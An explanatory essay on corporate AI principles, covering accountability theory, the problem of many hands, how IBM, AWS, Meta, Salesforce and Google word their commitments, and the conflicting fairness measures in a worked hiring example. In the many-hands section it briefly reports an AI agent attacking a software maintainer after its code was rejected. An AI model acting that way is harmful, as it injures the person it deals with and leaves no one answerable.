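# Corporate AI Principles and Engineering Responsibility: What Companies Promise and What They Leave Undefined

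## What corporate AI principles are and how to read them as commitments

Corporate AI principles are a company's published statement of the values and rules that it says govern its work on artificial intelligence. Most are short lists of values such as fairness, privacy, safety and transparency. Some add exclusions, or red lines, which are uses or products the company says it will not pursue. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have all published such statements, under various names. Inside such companies, the work of building these values into AI systems is called responsible AI (RAI), and managers expect engineers to follow the published principles when they collect data, train models and release products.

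Sentences in corporate AI principles differ in how much they oblige anyone to do. A commitment, in the strict sense, is a statement definite enough that an outsider could tell whether the company kept it. Many sentences in these principles don't meet that standard, often because they contain a qualifier, a word or phrase such as "appropriate" or "where possible" that lets whoever applies the principle decide what the duty requires. Companies write both kinds of sentence in the same confident future tense, so readers have to check the wording of each to tell which kind it is.

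### When and why companies began to publish

Most of the large technology companies' AI principles date from 2018 or later. Google published its principles in 2018, the year its employees protested against a Pentagon contract. Governments and non-profits were writing similar documents at the time. In Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University counted 634 AI "soft law" programmes published between 2001 and 2019, which they define as programmes that create substantial expectations governments cannot directly enforce. About 90% of the programmes dated from 2017 to 2019, and public bodies created 36% of them.

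Only 77 of the 200 large technology companies covered in the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall* had public AI principles. Nine of them first published theirs in 2025, compared with 19 in 2024. Oracle, TSMC, Spotify and Uber still had none.

Pressure from investors may explain some of the growth. Among the first 100 companies that the World Benchmarking Alliance tracked, the number with principles rose by only one between its first two counts, then by 14 after a coalition of investors began pressing companies on the subject in 2022. The Alliance says only that the two coincided. Reputation is another likely motive. Brent Mittelstadt's *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) observes that a developer who signs a code without enforceable duties gives up nothing and can gain trust immediately, and that such codes also give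 policymakers a reason not to regulate. A more charitable explanation is that legislation is slow, while a company can write and revise its own rules quickly and apply them in every country where it operates.

Critics use the term "ethics-washing" for ethical language that serves a company's reputation in place of a binding constraint. The evidence for it is mostly indirect. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) found some form of the word "ethics" in only 16 of 424 articles on OpenAI's website, while "safe" and "safety" occurred 687 times in 2024 alone. These counts measure vocabulary and are weak evidence of what a firm does, since it can file discrimination testing under safety or write about ethics often without testing its models at all.

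### Responsibility and accountability

Responsibility means having a duty to see that something happens or does not happen. Accountability means having to explain one's conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Suppose a bank is building a model to score loan applications, and a manager assigns an engineer to test it for errors before release. Testing is now her responsibility. If she skips the tests and nobody asks for the results, she has failed in that responsibility without being held accountable. If the bank has a review board that can request her test records, find them inadequate and delay the release, she is accountable too. Responsibility and accountability can also fall on different people. The head of lending, who did not work on the model, may have to answer to a regulator for its mistakes.

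The definition of accountability comes from political science. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), described it as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a superior, a court, a parliament or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens held that the possibility of consequences is essential, even if none are imposed, because it separates being held to account from volunteering information. He preferred "consequences" to "sanctions" because some forums, such as ombudsmen, often cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress, and bad publicity can end a career without a formal penalty.

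Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but his definition fits companies well enough, and AI researchers have widely adopted it. He excluded information that an actor gives to the public at large, and he did not accept transparency as a substitute for accountability, because openness does not ensure that any particular forum will examine what is disclosed. A company that posts its principles and an annual progress report is therefore open but not yet accountable to anyone. Bovens did allow an actor to take on the obligation voluntarily, so a company's internal review board can qualify as a forum if it really can question, judge and stop things. But such a board depends on the company it judges, which appoints its members and can dissolve it.

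### Standards, terms of service, contracts, codes and law

Laws, contracts and professional codes apply to an AI product alongside the company's principles, and most of them come with a forum of some sort. For laws, the forum is a court. Bovens considered legal accountability the least ambiguous kind because courts work from detailed standards in statutes and precedents. A contract lets each party sue the other over a broken term, but it usually gives no such right to an outsider whom the product harms. A professional code binds every member of the profession, and in medicine a disciplinary tribunal can examine how a physician treated a particular patient. The computing associations ACM and IEEE also have codes, but expulsion is the most either can impose on an offender. Mittelstadt pointed out that expulsion hardly matters because, with some national exceptions, nobody needs a licence to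 write software.

Engineering standards are more specific than corporate AI principles. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) explained in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* that standards of care spell out the conduct and outputs expected of sound work, which gives reviewers a baseline for spotting departures. In AI, these standards include documenting datasets and auditing a system's outputs. If an engineer skips a required test, a colleague who checks the work can identify where it departed from the standard.

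Unlike AI principles, terms of service bind the customer, and software companies have long used them to disclaim liability for what their products do. A company can promise care in its principles and use its terms to disclaim liability for carelessness, and only the terms are likely to come up in court.

AI principles are the weakest of these documents. The company writes them, decides what they mean, and can rewrite them whenever it likes. No outside body can apply them unless a statute, a contract or a regulator gives them force.

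### The problem of many hands

A forum with real powers still needs someone to question, and with software that person can be hard to find. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed four barriers to accountability in a computerised society. The first was "many hands", the difficulty of saying who answers for the harm a system does when many people contributed to it. The phrase is older than her list; Bovens cites a 1980 article by the political theorist Dennis Thompson on the moral responsibility of public officials.

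Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum herself, describe four levels at which the difficulty arises. No single person at a company makes all the decisions about developing its software. Separate groups of engineers write separate parts, often on top of code from elsewhere. The program then depends on other programs, which may be unreliable, and on hardware, which may fail in ways that look like faults in the code. Machine learning adds more people at every level. In the bank's case, one team chose the historical loan data, another adapted a pre-trained model from an outside company, a product manager set the score below which the bank refuses a loan, and another group monitors the results. If the model turns away creditworthy applicants, each of them can sincerely point to somebody else's decision.

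Bovens described four ways for a forum to deal with this problem. It can hold accountable the organisation, the person at the top, every member equally, or each individual in proportion to what they did. He thought the last option was the fairest, and that holding every member equally accountable was hard to defend in most cases. AI principles nearly always begin with "we", which in effect assigns responsibility to the organisation. That would work well enough if an outside forum could make the organisation answer for its conduct. Without such a forum, engineers and executives can each assume that the duty belongs to someone else.

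AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, may make matters worse. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) argues that accountability is impossible in some arrangements, however hard people try, because no available actor can answer for what happened. In one case it describes, an agent built on the open-source system OpenClaw attacked the maintainer of a software project after code it had submitted was rejected, and the person operating the agent could not be identified. The paper also draws on 27 interviews with AI professionals, some of whom did not know of any accountability standards or had never encountered them. The interviews cannot show how common this is, because the researchers chose interviewees for their expertise, not at random.

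### Six questions to put to any sentence

Cooper and colleagues, drawing on Bovens, list four things that any accountability arrangement must settle: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. Corporate principles need a slightly longer list, because their key words are often undefined and the company can change the principles on its own. The six questions are who is bound, what they must do, how compliance is measured, who judges it, what happens after a breach, and how the text can be changed.

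Two invented sentences show how corporate AI principles work. One is a pledge like those in many companies' principles. The other is a requirement, a specific step that a team must complete. It refers to an impact assessment, which is a document written before release that lists a system's uses, the people affected, the likely harms and the safeguards.

| Question | "We will design AI responsibly" | "No model ships without a signed impact assessment" |
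|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | The company as a whole; no person or team | Anyone with the power to release a model, though no post or name appears |
| To do what? | Design AI in a certain manner; nothing on sale or later use | Have a signed assessment before release |
| By what measure? | "Responsibly", undefined | Whether the signed document exists; nothing on its quality |
| Who judges? | No answer | No answer; even the signatory is unspecified |
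| What follows a breach? | No answer | No answer |
| How can the text be changed? | No answer | No answer |

The design pledge does not define a measure of responsibility, so it also fails on everything that depends on one. Two engineers who disagree about whether a product is responsible cannot settle the matter by rereading the pledge, and an outsider cannot show that the company broke its word. The shipping rule is much better because someone with access to the files could check in an afternoon whether every released model had its assessment. Microsoft's internal Responsible AI Standard contains requirements of this general type.

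The shipping rule is still easy to satisfy. A company could sign a blank form, or complete a thorough assessment that predicts serious harm and release the product anyway, because the rule only requires a document. It could also decide that a preview for selected customers or an update to an existing model does not count as shipping. Closing these gaps takes a longer rule, such as: before any customer receives a new or updated model, a reviewer outside the product team must approve its impact assessment; the board's audit committee checks the records each quarter; the company withdraws any model released without approval; and it announces changes to this rule 90 days ahead. Outsiders would still need to see the records to check that the company follows the rule.

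Only about 30% of the 634 soft-law programmes in the Arizona State database publicly mention any mechanism for enforcement or implementation. Some may have mechanisms that they keep private, and many are not corporate, so the figure is a rough guide to company practice. Gutierrez explained it to Tech Monitor by saying that organisations will stop enforcing a programme when they find it is not in their interest. The World Benchmarking Alliance looked only at companies and found that 24 of its 200 explained how they govern AI internally. None showed evidence of a comprehensive human rights impact assessment of its AI systems. A year earlier it had credited 16 companies with such assessments, but it has since strengthened its criteria, so the drop to zero doesn't necessarily mean that companies are doing less.

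### Mittelstadt's argument that principles are not enough

There is a case against relying on even well-drafted principles. Mittelstadt compared AI development with medicine because reviews had found that AI principles resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics (respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice). Medicine has had some success with principles, but he argued that it owes this to four supports that AI development lacks.

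The first is a common aim. Doctors and patients both want the patient to get better, and the law reinforces this with fiduciary duties, which oblige a professional to put the client's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient. Their companies' main fiduciary duties run to shareholders, so public and private interests compete. Mittelstadt acknowledged that hospitals also have budgets to balance and drug companies also seek profit, but he argued that strict regulation stops those pressures from overriding the patient's welfare, and that AI had no comparable framework. He did not expect reputation to fill the gap, because it matters only while the public is paying attention. A later survey experiment, *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), partly supports him. The researchers hoped to show that consumer preferences could give companies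 a commercial motive for ethics, and among 829 participants in four countries they found clear preferences for privacy, fairness and transparency. But the largest group, 47% of participants, showed no particular preference for any principle except responsibility.

Medicine also has a professional history. The American Medical Association's code dates from 1847. Its early form was paternalistic, with much about a doctor's conduct and little about the patient's own choices, and respect for autonomy grew later. Some of the sharpest revisions followed atrocities. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 came after Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 responded to abuses that included the Tuskegee syphilis study in the United States. This history produced a detailed account of what a good doctor does. AI developers, who come from many disciplines with different habits, have no such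 account. Mittelstadt argued that without one, words like "fairness" and "dignity" conceal disagreement, because people who sincerely endorse the same word may want quite different systems.

He next discusses methods for putting principles into practice. Hospitals have ethics committees, licensing boards and precedents for turning principles into specific rules. Doctors follow institutional policies that already incorporate the principles, so they seldom consult the principles themselves. Turning a principle into a requirement takes a fresh value judgement at each step, so agreement on the principle does not justify the particular test or threshold that results. Methods for building values into technology exist, but researchers have tried them mainly in universities, and they take time and money that a commercial team may not want to spend.

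The fourth support is accountability. A negligent doctor can lose a licence or face a malpractice suit, but Mittelstadt found nothing comparable for most of what an AI developer does. He cited a meta-analysis of research on professional behaviour in which merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical conduct. Codes made a difference only where organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) draws the same contrast with medicine and asks on whom anyone could impose the rules.

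Mittelstadt concluded that shared principles cannot guarantee ethical AI. This is easy to accept, since medicine's arrangements guarantee nothing either, and he acknowledged that they have not prevented negligence. His evidence is weaker for the more interesting claim that principles will change rather little without the four supports. It rests largely on an analogy with a single profession, and medicine adopted its principles before all its supports were in place. Those principles then helped to shape the supports that came later. His premise about accountability is also somewhat out of date since 2019. The European Union's AI Act, for example, provides for fundamental rights impact assessments of high-risk systems.

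### What principles can still do

*The uselessness of AI ethics* (Munn, 2022) goes further than Mittelstadt, calling AI principles "meaningless", "isolated" and "toothless". The best reply to both is that a principle can be useful long before anyone can enforce it.

A set of principles can supply a shared language. Mittelstadt granted that in medicine, the four principles gave doctors, lawyers and ethics committees common terms for identifying a problem. A team that has "privacy" on its list of release topics will at least discuss privacy, and an engineer who raises it does not first have to persuade colleagues that it belongs in the meeting.

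Principles can also lead to binding rules. The British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL) expects non-binding AI principles and standards to shape later regulation, much as the medical codes contributed to research law. This takes time and can easily fail. The Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, which draws on the same database of 634 programmes, reports that the soft law that worked better had credible indirect enforcement and a reputation for legitimacy. A page of values on a company website initially lacks both.

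Published principles also give people grounds to object. An employee, investor or journalist who can quote a company's own words has a stronger position than one who must argue from general morality, because the company has already conceded the premise. Mittelstadt found some hope in the protests at Google, though he warned that people who put the public interest ahead of their employer's often suffer serious personal consequences. Published words help more when they are definite. An engineer who objects under the design pledge will have to debate the meaning of "responsibly" with her manager, who will probably win, whereas under the shipping rule she can ask to see the signed assessment.

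## The principles most companies share, tested on fairness

IBM, Amazon, Meta and Salesforce all publish AI principles, most of which resemble the design pledge more than the shipping rule. IBM sorts ten values under three headings. *Responsible AI*, from Amazon's cloud-computing division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), defines eight "dimensions" in one line each. Meta names five principles in one sentence without defining them. Salesforce, which sells customer-relations software, has five principles for AI agents.

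| | IBM | AWS | Meta | Salesforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values named | Augmenting human capabilities, responsible data governance, openness; transparency, fairness and human value alignment, robustness, privacy; human agency, societal wellbeing, environmental sustainability | Fairness, explainability, privacy and security, safety, controllability, veracity and robustness, governance, transparency | Privacy and security, fairness and inclusion, robustness and safety, transparency and control, accountability and governance | Accuracy, safety, transparency, human oversight and accessibility, responsible use of resources |
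| Exclusions | None | None in the list; separate terms limit customers | None | None in the principles; a separate policy limits customers |
| Named decision-maker | Responsible Technology Board, co-chaired by Betsy Greytok and Francesca Rossi | None | None | Office of Ethical and Humane Use guides the work, alongside several councils and committees |
| Stated consequence of a breach | None | None | None | None |
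| Date of last change | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |

No company dates its list, so readers can find out what has changed only if they kept an old copy. Salesforce's principles have changed since its *Trusted AI and Agents Impact Report* (2025), which included a safety principle that began "Mitigate bias, toxicity, and harmful outputs" and mentioned bias assessments. The current equivalent is about reducing toxic responses and unsafe actions "across different users and situations", and the words "bias" and "fairness" no longer appear anywhere in the principles. Salesforce may well test for bias as much as before, but an engineer there who wants to object to a biased product can no longer quote that commitment from the current principles.

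Salesforce's firmest published rules apply to its customers. Its AI Acceptable Use Policy (Salesforce, 2025) bars them from using its AI for social scoring, payday-lending decisions and other purposes, and treats a violation as a material breach of contract. Customers can use the AI in automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects only if a person makes the final decision and the customer is open about the AI's role. The policy is dated August 5, 2025, and under its terms Salesforce can change it with immediate effect by posting a new version. It therefore answers most of the six questions, but only about the customer's conduct. The nearest thing to an exclusion on Salesforce's own conduct is its decision, after a review in 2017, not to develop facial recognition. Salesforce describes this as a choice it made and does not promise to keep to it.

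Meta names its decision-makers where it considers the stakes high enough. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk decides whether a frontier model needs more testing, needs more safeguards or is ready to deploy. The framework, announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (Meta, 2026), currently covers only catastrophic risks: chemical and biological, cybersecurity, and loss of control. Meta's five principles do not name anyone to make the equivalent decisions about fairness.

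### How far such documents agree

The overlap between these companies is typical. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, reviewed 84 documents from companies, governments and other bodies. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, compared 36 prominent documents and found more agreement. All 36 mentioned fairness and non-discrimination, while privacy and accountability each appeared in 97%, and transparency and explainability in 94%.

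Such counts depend on how researchers group words together. Carroll and colleagues, who built their survey on the Jobin study, report that it counted equality, equity, diversity, consistency and accessibility as "justice and fairness", along with remedy, redress and the ability to challenge a decision. A company that offers disabled applicants an accessible form would therefore count as endorsing the same principle as one that offers rejected applicants an appeal, although the two promises are quite different. Jobin and her co-authors themselves reported substantial disagreement over what the shared principles mean.

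The companies' definitions of fairness have little in common. IBM says AI systems should "operate fairly within their intended context", which is a circular definition. It had earlier claimed that "properly calibrated" AI can help people choose more fairly, which places no duty on IBM. AWS defines fairness as "considering impacts on different groups of stakeholders". A team could meet this definition by measuring how its model treats two groups and discussing the gap, without doing anything to reduce it.

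Meta has been more specific and more candid. According to Meta's *Responsible AI*, the company's products should "work equally well for all people", which sounds like something an engineer could test. But Facebook (2021), as the company was then called, had already acknowledged that the meaning of fairness is often "unclear and contested" and that no number, checklist or mathematical definition can capture it. That position is reasonable, but it leaves engineers without a way to know whether a model is fair before they release it.

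### One hiring model, measured several ways

Suppose an employer uses a model to screen 200 job applicants, 100 from each of two groups. Group A has 50 qualified applicants and group B has 20, so their base rates (the proportions who are qualified) are 50% and 20%. In both groups, the model accepts 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones. It therefore accepts 45 applicants from group A, 40 correctly and 5 by mistake, and 24 from group B, 16 correctly and 8 by mistake.

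| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants accepted | 80% (40 of 50) | 80% (16 of 20) |
| Unqualified applicants accepted | 10% (5 of 50) | 10% (8 of 80) |
| Selection rate (all applicants accepted) | 45% | 24% |
| Acceptances that are correct | 89% (40 of 45) | 67% (16 of 24) |
| All decisions that are correct | 85% | 88% |

The engineer is told to "avoid unfair bias". If she looks at the error rates, she has succeeded, because qualified applicants are accepted at the same rate in both groups, and unqualified applicants are also accepted at the same rate in both groups. But an applicant from group B might look at the selection rates and see that people in group A are nearly twice as likely to be accepted. The manager who interviews the accepted candidates will notice that a third of those from group B are unqualified, compared with a ninth of those from group A,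 and may begin to doubt every candidate from group B. By overall accuracy, which is one way to read "work equally well", the model does slightly better for group B.

The phrase "avoid unfair bias" does not specify which of these measures she must equalise, and equalising one makes another worse. To make both selection rates 45%, she has to accept 21 more people from group B. Only 4 qualified people remain in that group, so at least 17 of the 21 will be unqualified, and fewer than half of group B's acceptances will be correct. If she cuts group A to 24 acceptances instead, at least 16 qualified people lose their places because of the group they belong to.

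She could also equalise the share of acceptances that are correct. Group B would reach group A's 89% if she removed 6 of its 8 mistaken acceptances and somehow kept all 16 correct ones. An unqualified applicant from group A would then be four times as likely to be accepted as one from group B (10% against 2.5%). The selection rates would also be further apart, at 45% for group A and 18% for group B.

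### Why better engineering does not remove the conflict

Let *b* be the base rate, *q* the share of qualified applicants the model accepts, and *u* the share of unqualified applicants it accepts. Then:

- selection rate = *bq* + (1 − *b*)*u*
- share of acceptances that are correct = *bq* / (*bq* + (1 − *b*)*u*)

Equal error rates mean that *q* and *u* are the same for both groups. But *b* is still in both formulas, so if the base rates differ, the results will generally differ too. The exceptions don't help much. Selection rates match if *q* equals *u*, but then the model is no more likely to accept a qualified applicant than an unqualified one. The share of correct acceptances matches if *u* is zero, but then the model must never accept an unqualified applicant. Even a perfect model, which accepted all the qualified applicants and nobody else, would select 50% of group A and 20% of group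 B, a wider gap than the flawed model produced.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a general version of this result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Alexandra Chouldechova published a closely related proof at almost the same time, in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). If two groups have different base rates and the model makes mistakes, its error rates and the trustworthiness of its results generally can't both be equal across the groups.

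Both papers discussed a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to score defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had wrongly rated Black defendants as higher-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant roughly the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Each side was broadly right about the measure it had chosen. Because the recorded rates of reoffending differed between the groups, no adjustment to the tool could have satisfied both measures.

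Another difficulty with the hiring example is knowing whether 50 people in group A and 20 in group B are really the qualified ones. In practice, "qualified" usually means roughly "resembles people whom past managers rated highly". Suppose those managers were prejudiced, and 10 of the applicants from group B whom the data mark as unqualified could in fact do the job. If the model accepts one of those 10, as it would at its usual rate for applicants marked unqualified, it has accepted 17 of the 30 people in group B who are really qualified, or 57%, while the engineer's test would still show 80%.

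Forrester's *Advertisers Beware* raises this objection to a system that Meta built to distribute ads more evenly between groups. Forrester says there are 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, and warns advertisers that by using the system they implicitly accept Meta's choice among them. It interprets Meta's definition to mean that equally eligible men and women should be equally likely to see an ad. It then asks who determines eligibility, since past inequities may have shaped that decision.

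Much of the disagreement over measures depends on whether people trust the data on who is qualified. Someone who trusts the data has good reason to prefer equal error rates, which give equally qualified people equal chances. Someone who thinks the data reflect past discrimination will put more weight on selection rates, which don't depend on anyone's judgement of who was qualified. Both positions are defensible, and neither fits the words "avoid unfair bias" better than the other.

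### Who could choose the measure

Engineers often choose a fairness measure by default, because their testing software reports only some measures. Facebook's internal tool, Fairness Flow, detected "certain forms of potential statistical bias" in certain types of model, so whoever selected those forms had already made part of the decision. Facebook also offered product teams advice from a group of experts, but the teams set their own fairness goals.

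AWS leaves the decision to its customers, whose task is "making deliberate design choices" for their own uses. AWS's *Responsible AI Lens*, a guide for people building AI systems, presents the dimensions as a way to organise those decisions. There is a good argument for this, since a cloud provider does not know who will apply for a customer's jobs. The danger is another case of the problem of many hands, this time among parties linked by contract. An employer who buys a screening tool built on AWS may assume that somebody upstream has already dealt with fairness.

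A review board is a better candidate for choosing a fairness measure. Setting standards is part of the mission of IBM's Responsible Technology Board, so it could presumably decide which measure applies to hiring tools. At Salesforce, product managers in the Office of Ethical and Humane Use lead a "Trusted AI Review". Salesforce's *Trust in the Era of Agents* reports that in its 2026 fiscal year the company reviewed more than 370 internal uses of AI and more than 240 customer-facing capabilities before deployment. The published highlights omit the number that reviewers delayed or refused, which would be more useful. Reviewers who had to debate what fairness means in each of more than 600 reviews a year would probably reach inconsistent answers.

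Inconsistency is even more likely in a company with many independent parts. In *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations*, Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues (2025), researchers from Stanford and the luxury group LVMH, studied a multinational with more than 50 business units in retail, hospitality and other industries. Head office had issued a charter of principles, including fairness, explainability and privacy, that formally applied to every unit. Each unit had to devise its own way of complying, and in 2024 head office was still developing a way to check. The researchers found that units interpreted group guidance locally and that accountability for overseeing risk was inconsistent. The company's definitions of the principles were also still changing during the study. The hotel business and the shops could both sincerely claim to follow such a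 charter while equalising different measures in their hiring tools.

The executive responsible for hiring should choose the measure, with advice from lawyers, rather than leaving it to the engineer. The choice determines whether the model's mistakes harm qualified applicants from group A, qualified applicants from group B, or the employer, and nothing in the engineer's training qualifies her to decide that. American lawyers would probably look at selection rates first, because federal guidelines from 1978 treated a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact, and group B's rate is only 53% of group A's. The executive should put the choice and the reasons in writing before the test results arrive, or the team may be tempted to pick whichever measure the model passes. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard helps somewhat by setting separate goals for different kinds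 of unfairness. The engineer still needs to calculate every measure and explain which ones cannot be equal for both groups at the same time.

### Transparency to whom, and about what

"Transparency" also covers several different practices. The employer with the hiring model could tell applicants that it uses one, give each rejected applicant the main reasons for the decision, publish the error rates for both groups, or let a regulator inspect the training data. A company could do any one of these without the others.

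The four companies differ in what they offer. AWS's definition is about letting "stakeholders" make informed choices about their engagement with a system, but an applicant who needs a job and can only apply through the model has no real choice about using it. Salesforce wants people to know when they are dealing with AI but also wants to avoid "unnecessary or excessive signals", and its own designers judge what is excessive. Facebook distinguished between audiences more clearly than the others. It wrote about telling users when and how AI systems make decisions that affect them, and separately about discussing its models with outside experts and regulators in a way that protects privacy and trade secrets.

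IBM's wording has become looser. It used to say that companies "must be clear" about who trains their AI systems, what data they used and what went into the recommendations. An outsider could check most of that. IBM now says that information about a system's development "should be available to relevant stakeholders", which limits who should have access. It qualifies its description of explainability in the same way, calling for transparency "as relevant to a variety of stakeholders with a variety of objectives". A rejected applicant, the employer and a rival software company all have objectives, and IBM does not say whose count. Its current promise that systems will notify users when they are interacting with AI is more definite, but the user of a hiring model is arguably the recruiter, in which case the applicant might never be told.

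### When principles conflict

Companies present their values as a list, which gives no guidance on what to do when two of them conflict. Carroll and colleagues note that critics have made this point about AI principles generally, usually citing the conflict between transparency and privacy. In the hiring model, privacy conflicts with fairness, because the engineer can't calculate separate figures for the two groups unless she knows which group each of the 200 applicants belongs to. If the groups are racial or religious, a privacy principle discourages her from collecting that information.

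Meta acknowledges this conflict. It explains that improving fairness often requires measuring a system's effects on different groups, but the data may not exist, and collecting and storing them can raise privacy concerns. For its ads, Meta (2023) adopted a method that measures fairness in aggregate while protecting individuals' privacy. An employer could similarly have an outside body hold applicants' group labels and return only the totals. The totals would be enough to compare selection rates, but less useful to a rejected applicant who wanted to know whether the model had treated her differently because of her race.

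The other options also have drawbacks. The employer could ask applicants for the information, but some will decline, and those who answer may not be typical. It could infer race from names and addresses, but this would mean making sensitive and sometimes wrong guesses about people without their consent. Or it could collect nothing, which protects privacy but makes any bias very hard to detect.

Salesforce's customer policy shows how a rule against discrimination can hinder testing for it. The policy forbids customers from using Salesforce's AI to predict people's protected characteristics or categorise people by them, except in tools that identify and reduce bias "in Salesforce AI Services". On a literal reading, an employer could use the exception to check a Salesforce hiring tool, but it would breach its contract if it used the same AI to estimate applicants' ethnicity and check another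 supplier's tool for bias.

None of the four companies ranks its values. IBM comes closest, with a pillar calling for system design that "prioritizes and safeguards" consumers' privacy and data rights, but it does not say what privacy takes priority over. If privacy outranks fairness, the engineer should probably not collect the group labels. AWS advises customers to make informed decisions that "balance your business and technical requirements", which adds the customer's commercial interests to the conflict and leaves the customer to resolve it.

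## Google's 2018 principles and the four uses it ruled out

Google published its AI principles on 7 June 2018. Unlike IBM, AWS, Meta and Salesforce, it listed uses that it would not pursue itself. The list followed staff protests over Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI. Thousands of employees signed a petition in April asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract, and dozens resigned the next month, according to Kelleher's *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract* quotes the employees' letter, which asked Google to promise that neither it nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology".

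Days before the principles came out, Google confirmed that it would let the contract lapse in 2019. It still expected to talk to the Pentagon about how to finish the work without breaking its new rules, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*.

In Google's announcement, Pichai described the principles as "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". He also said that Google would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The employees had asked for much more than this. CBS News noted that Pichai did not specify how Google or its parent, Alphabet, would be accountable for following the principles.

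### Seven objectives and four factors

Google's *AI Principles* begins with seven objectives. AI should be socially beneficial, avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, be built and tested for safety, be accountable to people, incorporate privacy design principles, uphold high standards of scientific excellence, and be available for uses that accord with the other principles. The objectives on safety, accountability and privacy contain the word "appropriate" or "appropriately" five times. Google promises "appropriate human direction and control" and says it will test systems in constrained environments "in appropriate cases", which allows an engineer who skips such a test to say that her case was not an appropriate one.

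Under the last objective, Google lists four factors for evaluating how people are likely to use a technology:

- its primary purpose and likely use, including how easily someone could adapt it to a harmful one
- whether it is unique or generally available
- whether its use will have a significant impact
- whether Google is providing a general-purpose tool, integrating tools for a customer or building something custom

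Google does not say how much weight each of these factors gets, and it promises only to "work to limit" harmful applications. Kelleher cites a CNBC report that earlier Google guidelines were more explicit and that the company changed the wording because it cannot control every use of its technology.

### The four exclusions

The exclusions are more definite than the objectives. Only three of the six questions have the same answers for all four exclusions. The exclusions bind only Google, and only when it designs or deploys AI, so customers have no duties under them. Google states no consequence for a breach. It also wrote that the list "may evolve", without promising notice or a procedure. In February 2025 it removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance, as Nolan recalls in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026).

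| Exclusion | To do what? | By what measure? | Who judges? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall harm | Avoid technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm | Whether benefits "substantially outweigh" risks, with no scale for either | Google, because the test is what "we believe" |
| Weapons | Avoid weapons and other technologies for injuring people | "Principal purpose or implementation"; whether the technology "directly" facilitates injury | No answer |
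| Surveillance | Avoid technologies that gather or use information for improper surveillance | "Internationally accepted norms", which Google does not list | No answer |
| International law | Avoid technologies with an unlawful or abusive purpose | "Widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" | No answer |

The overall-harm exclusion is more a balancing test than an exclusion, because Google can proceed despite a material risk of harm if it believes that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks and adds "appropriate safety constraints". The first objective already contains a very similar test. Suppose a diagnostic tool would find 50 tumours a year that doctors miss, but would wrongly reassure 10 patients who have cancer. A reviewer could not tell from the principles whether five to one counts as "substantially". And because the test depends on what Google believes,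 a critic would have to show that Google did not believe the benefits were large enough, which is much harder than showing that it was wrong about them.

Google later gave its reviewers more guidance. Its *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) describes risk as the size of a harm multiplied by its likelihood and frequency. Reviewers also consider the harm of not launching, such as leaving patients without a useful diagnostic tool. Considering that harm is sensible, but it gives a team that wants to launch another argument for doing so.

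Google's weighing of risks and benefits can shift, as its image generators show. In 2022 Google withheld Imagen, its text-to-image model, partly because it tended to show people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. A year later, according to Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023), the company weighed the danger of deepfakes against the value of realistic images of people to small businesses, and decided to make such technology available with testing and filters. The change may reflect better safeguards, competition, or both. People testing Google's image models internally in 2022 had already complained that the models could not generate people when rival models could.

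The weapons exclusion is the firmest of the four, although its grammar is ambiguous. Google ruled out weapons "or other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly help someone else injure them. If the words about purpose apply only to "other technologies", Google ruled out every weapon. Kelleher took them to apply to weapons as well, and found it unclear which weapons that would cover. "Principal" also leaves room for technologies that injure people only as a secondary use, and "directly" leaves room for those that contribute indirectly. "Implementation" broadens the exclusion, because it seems to cover how people use a technology, whatever its designers intended.

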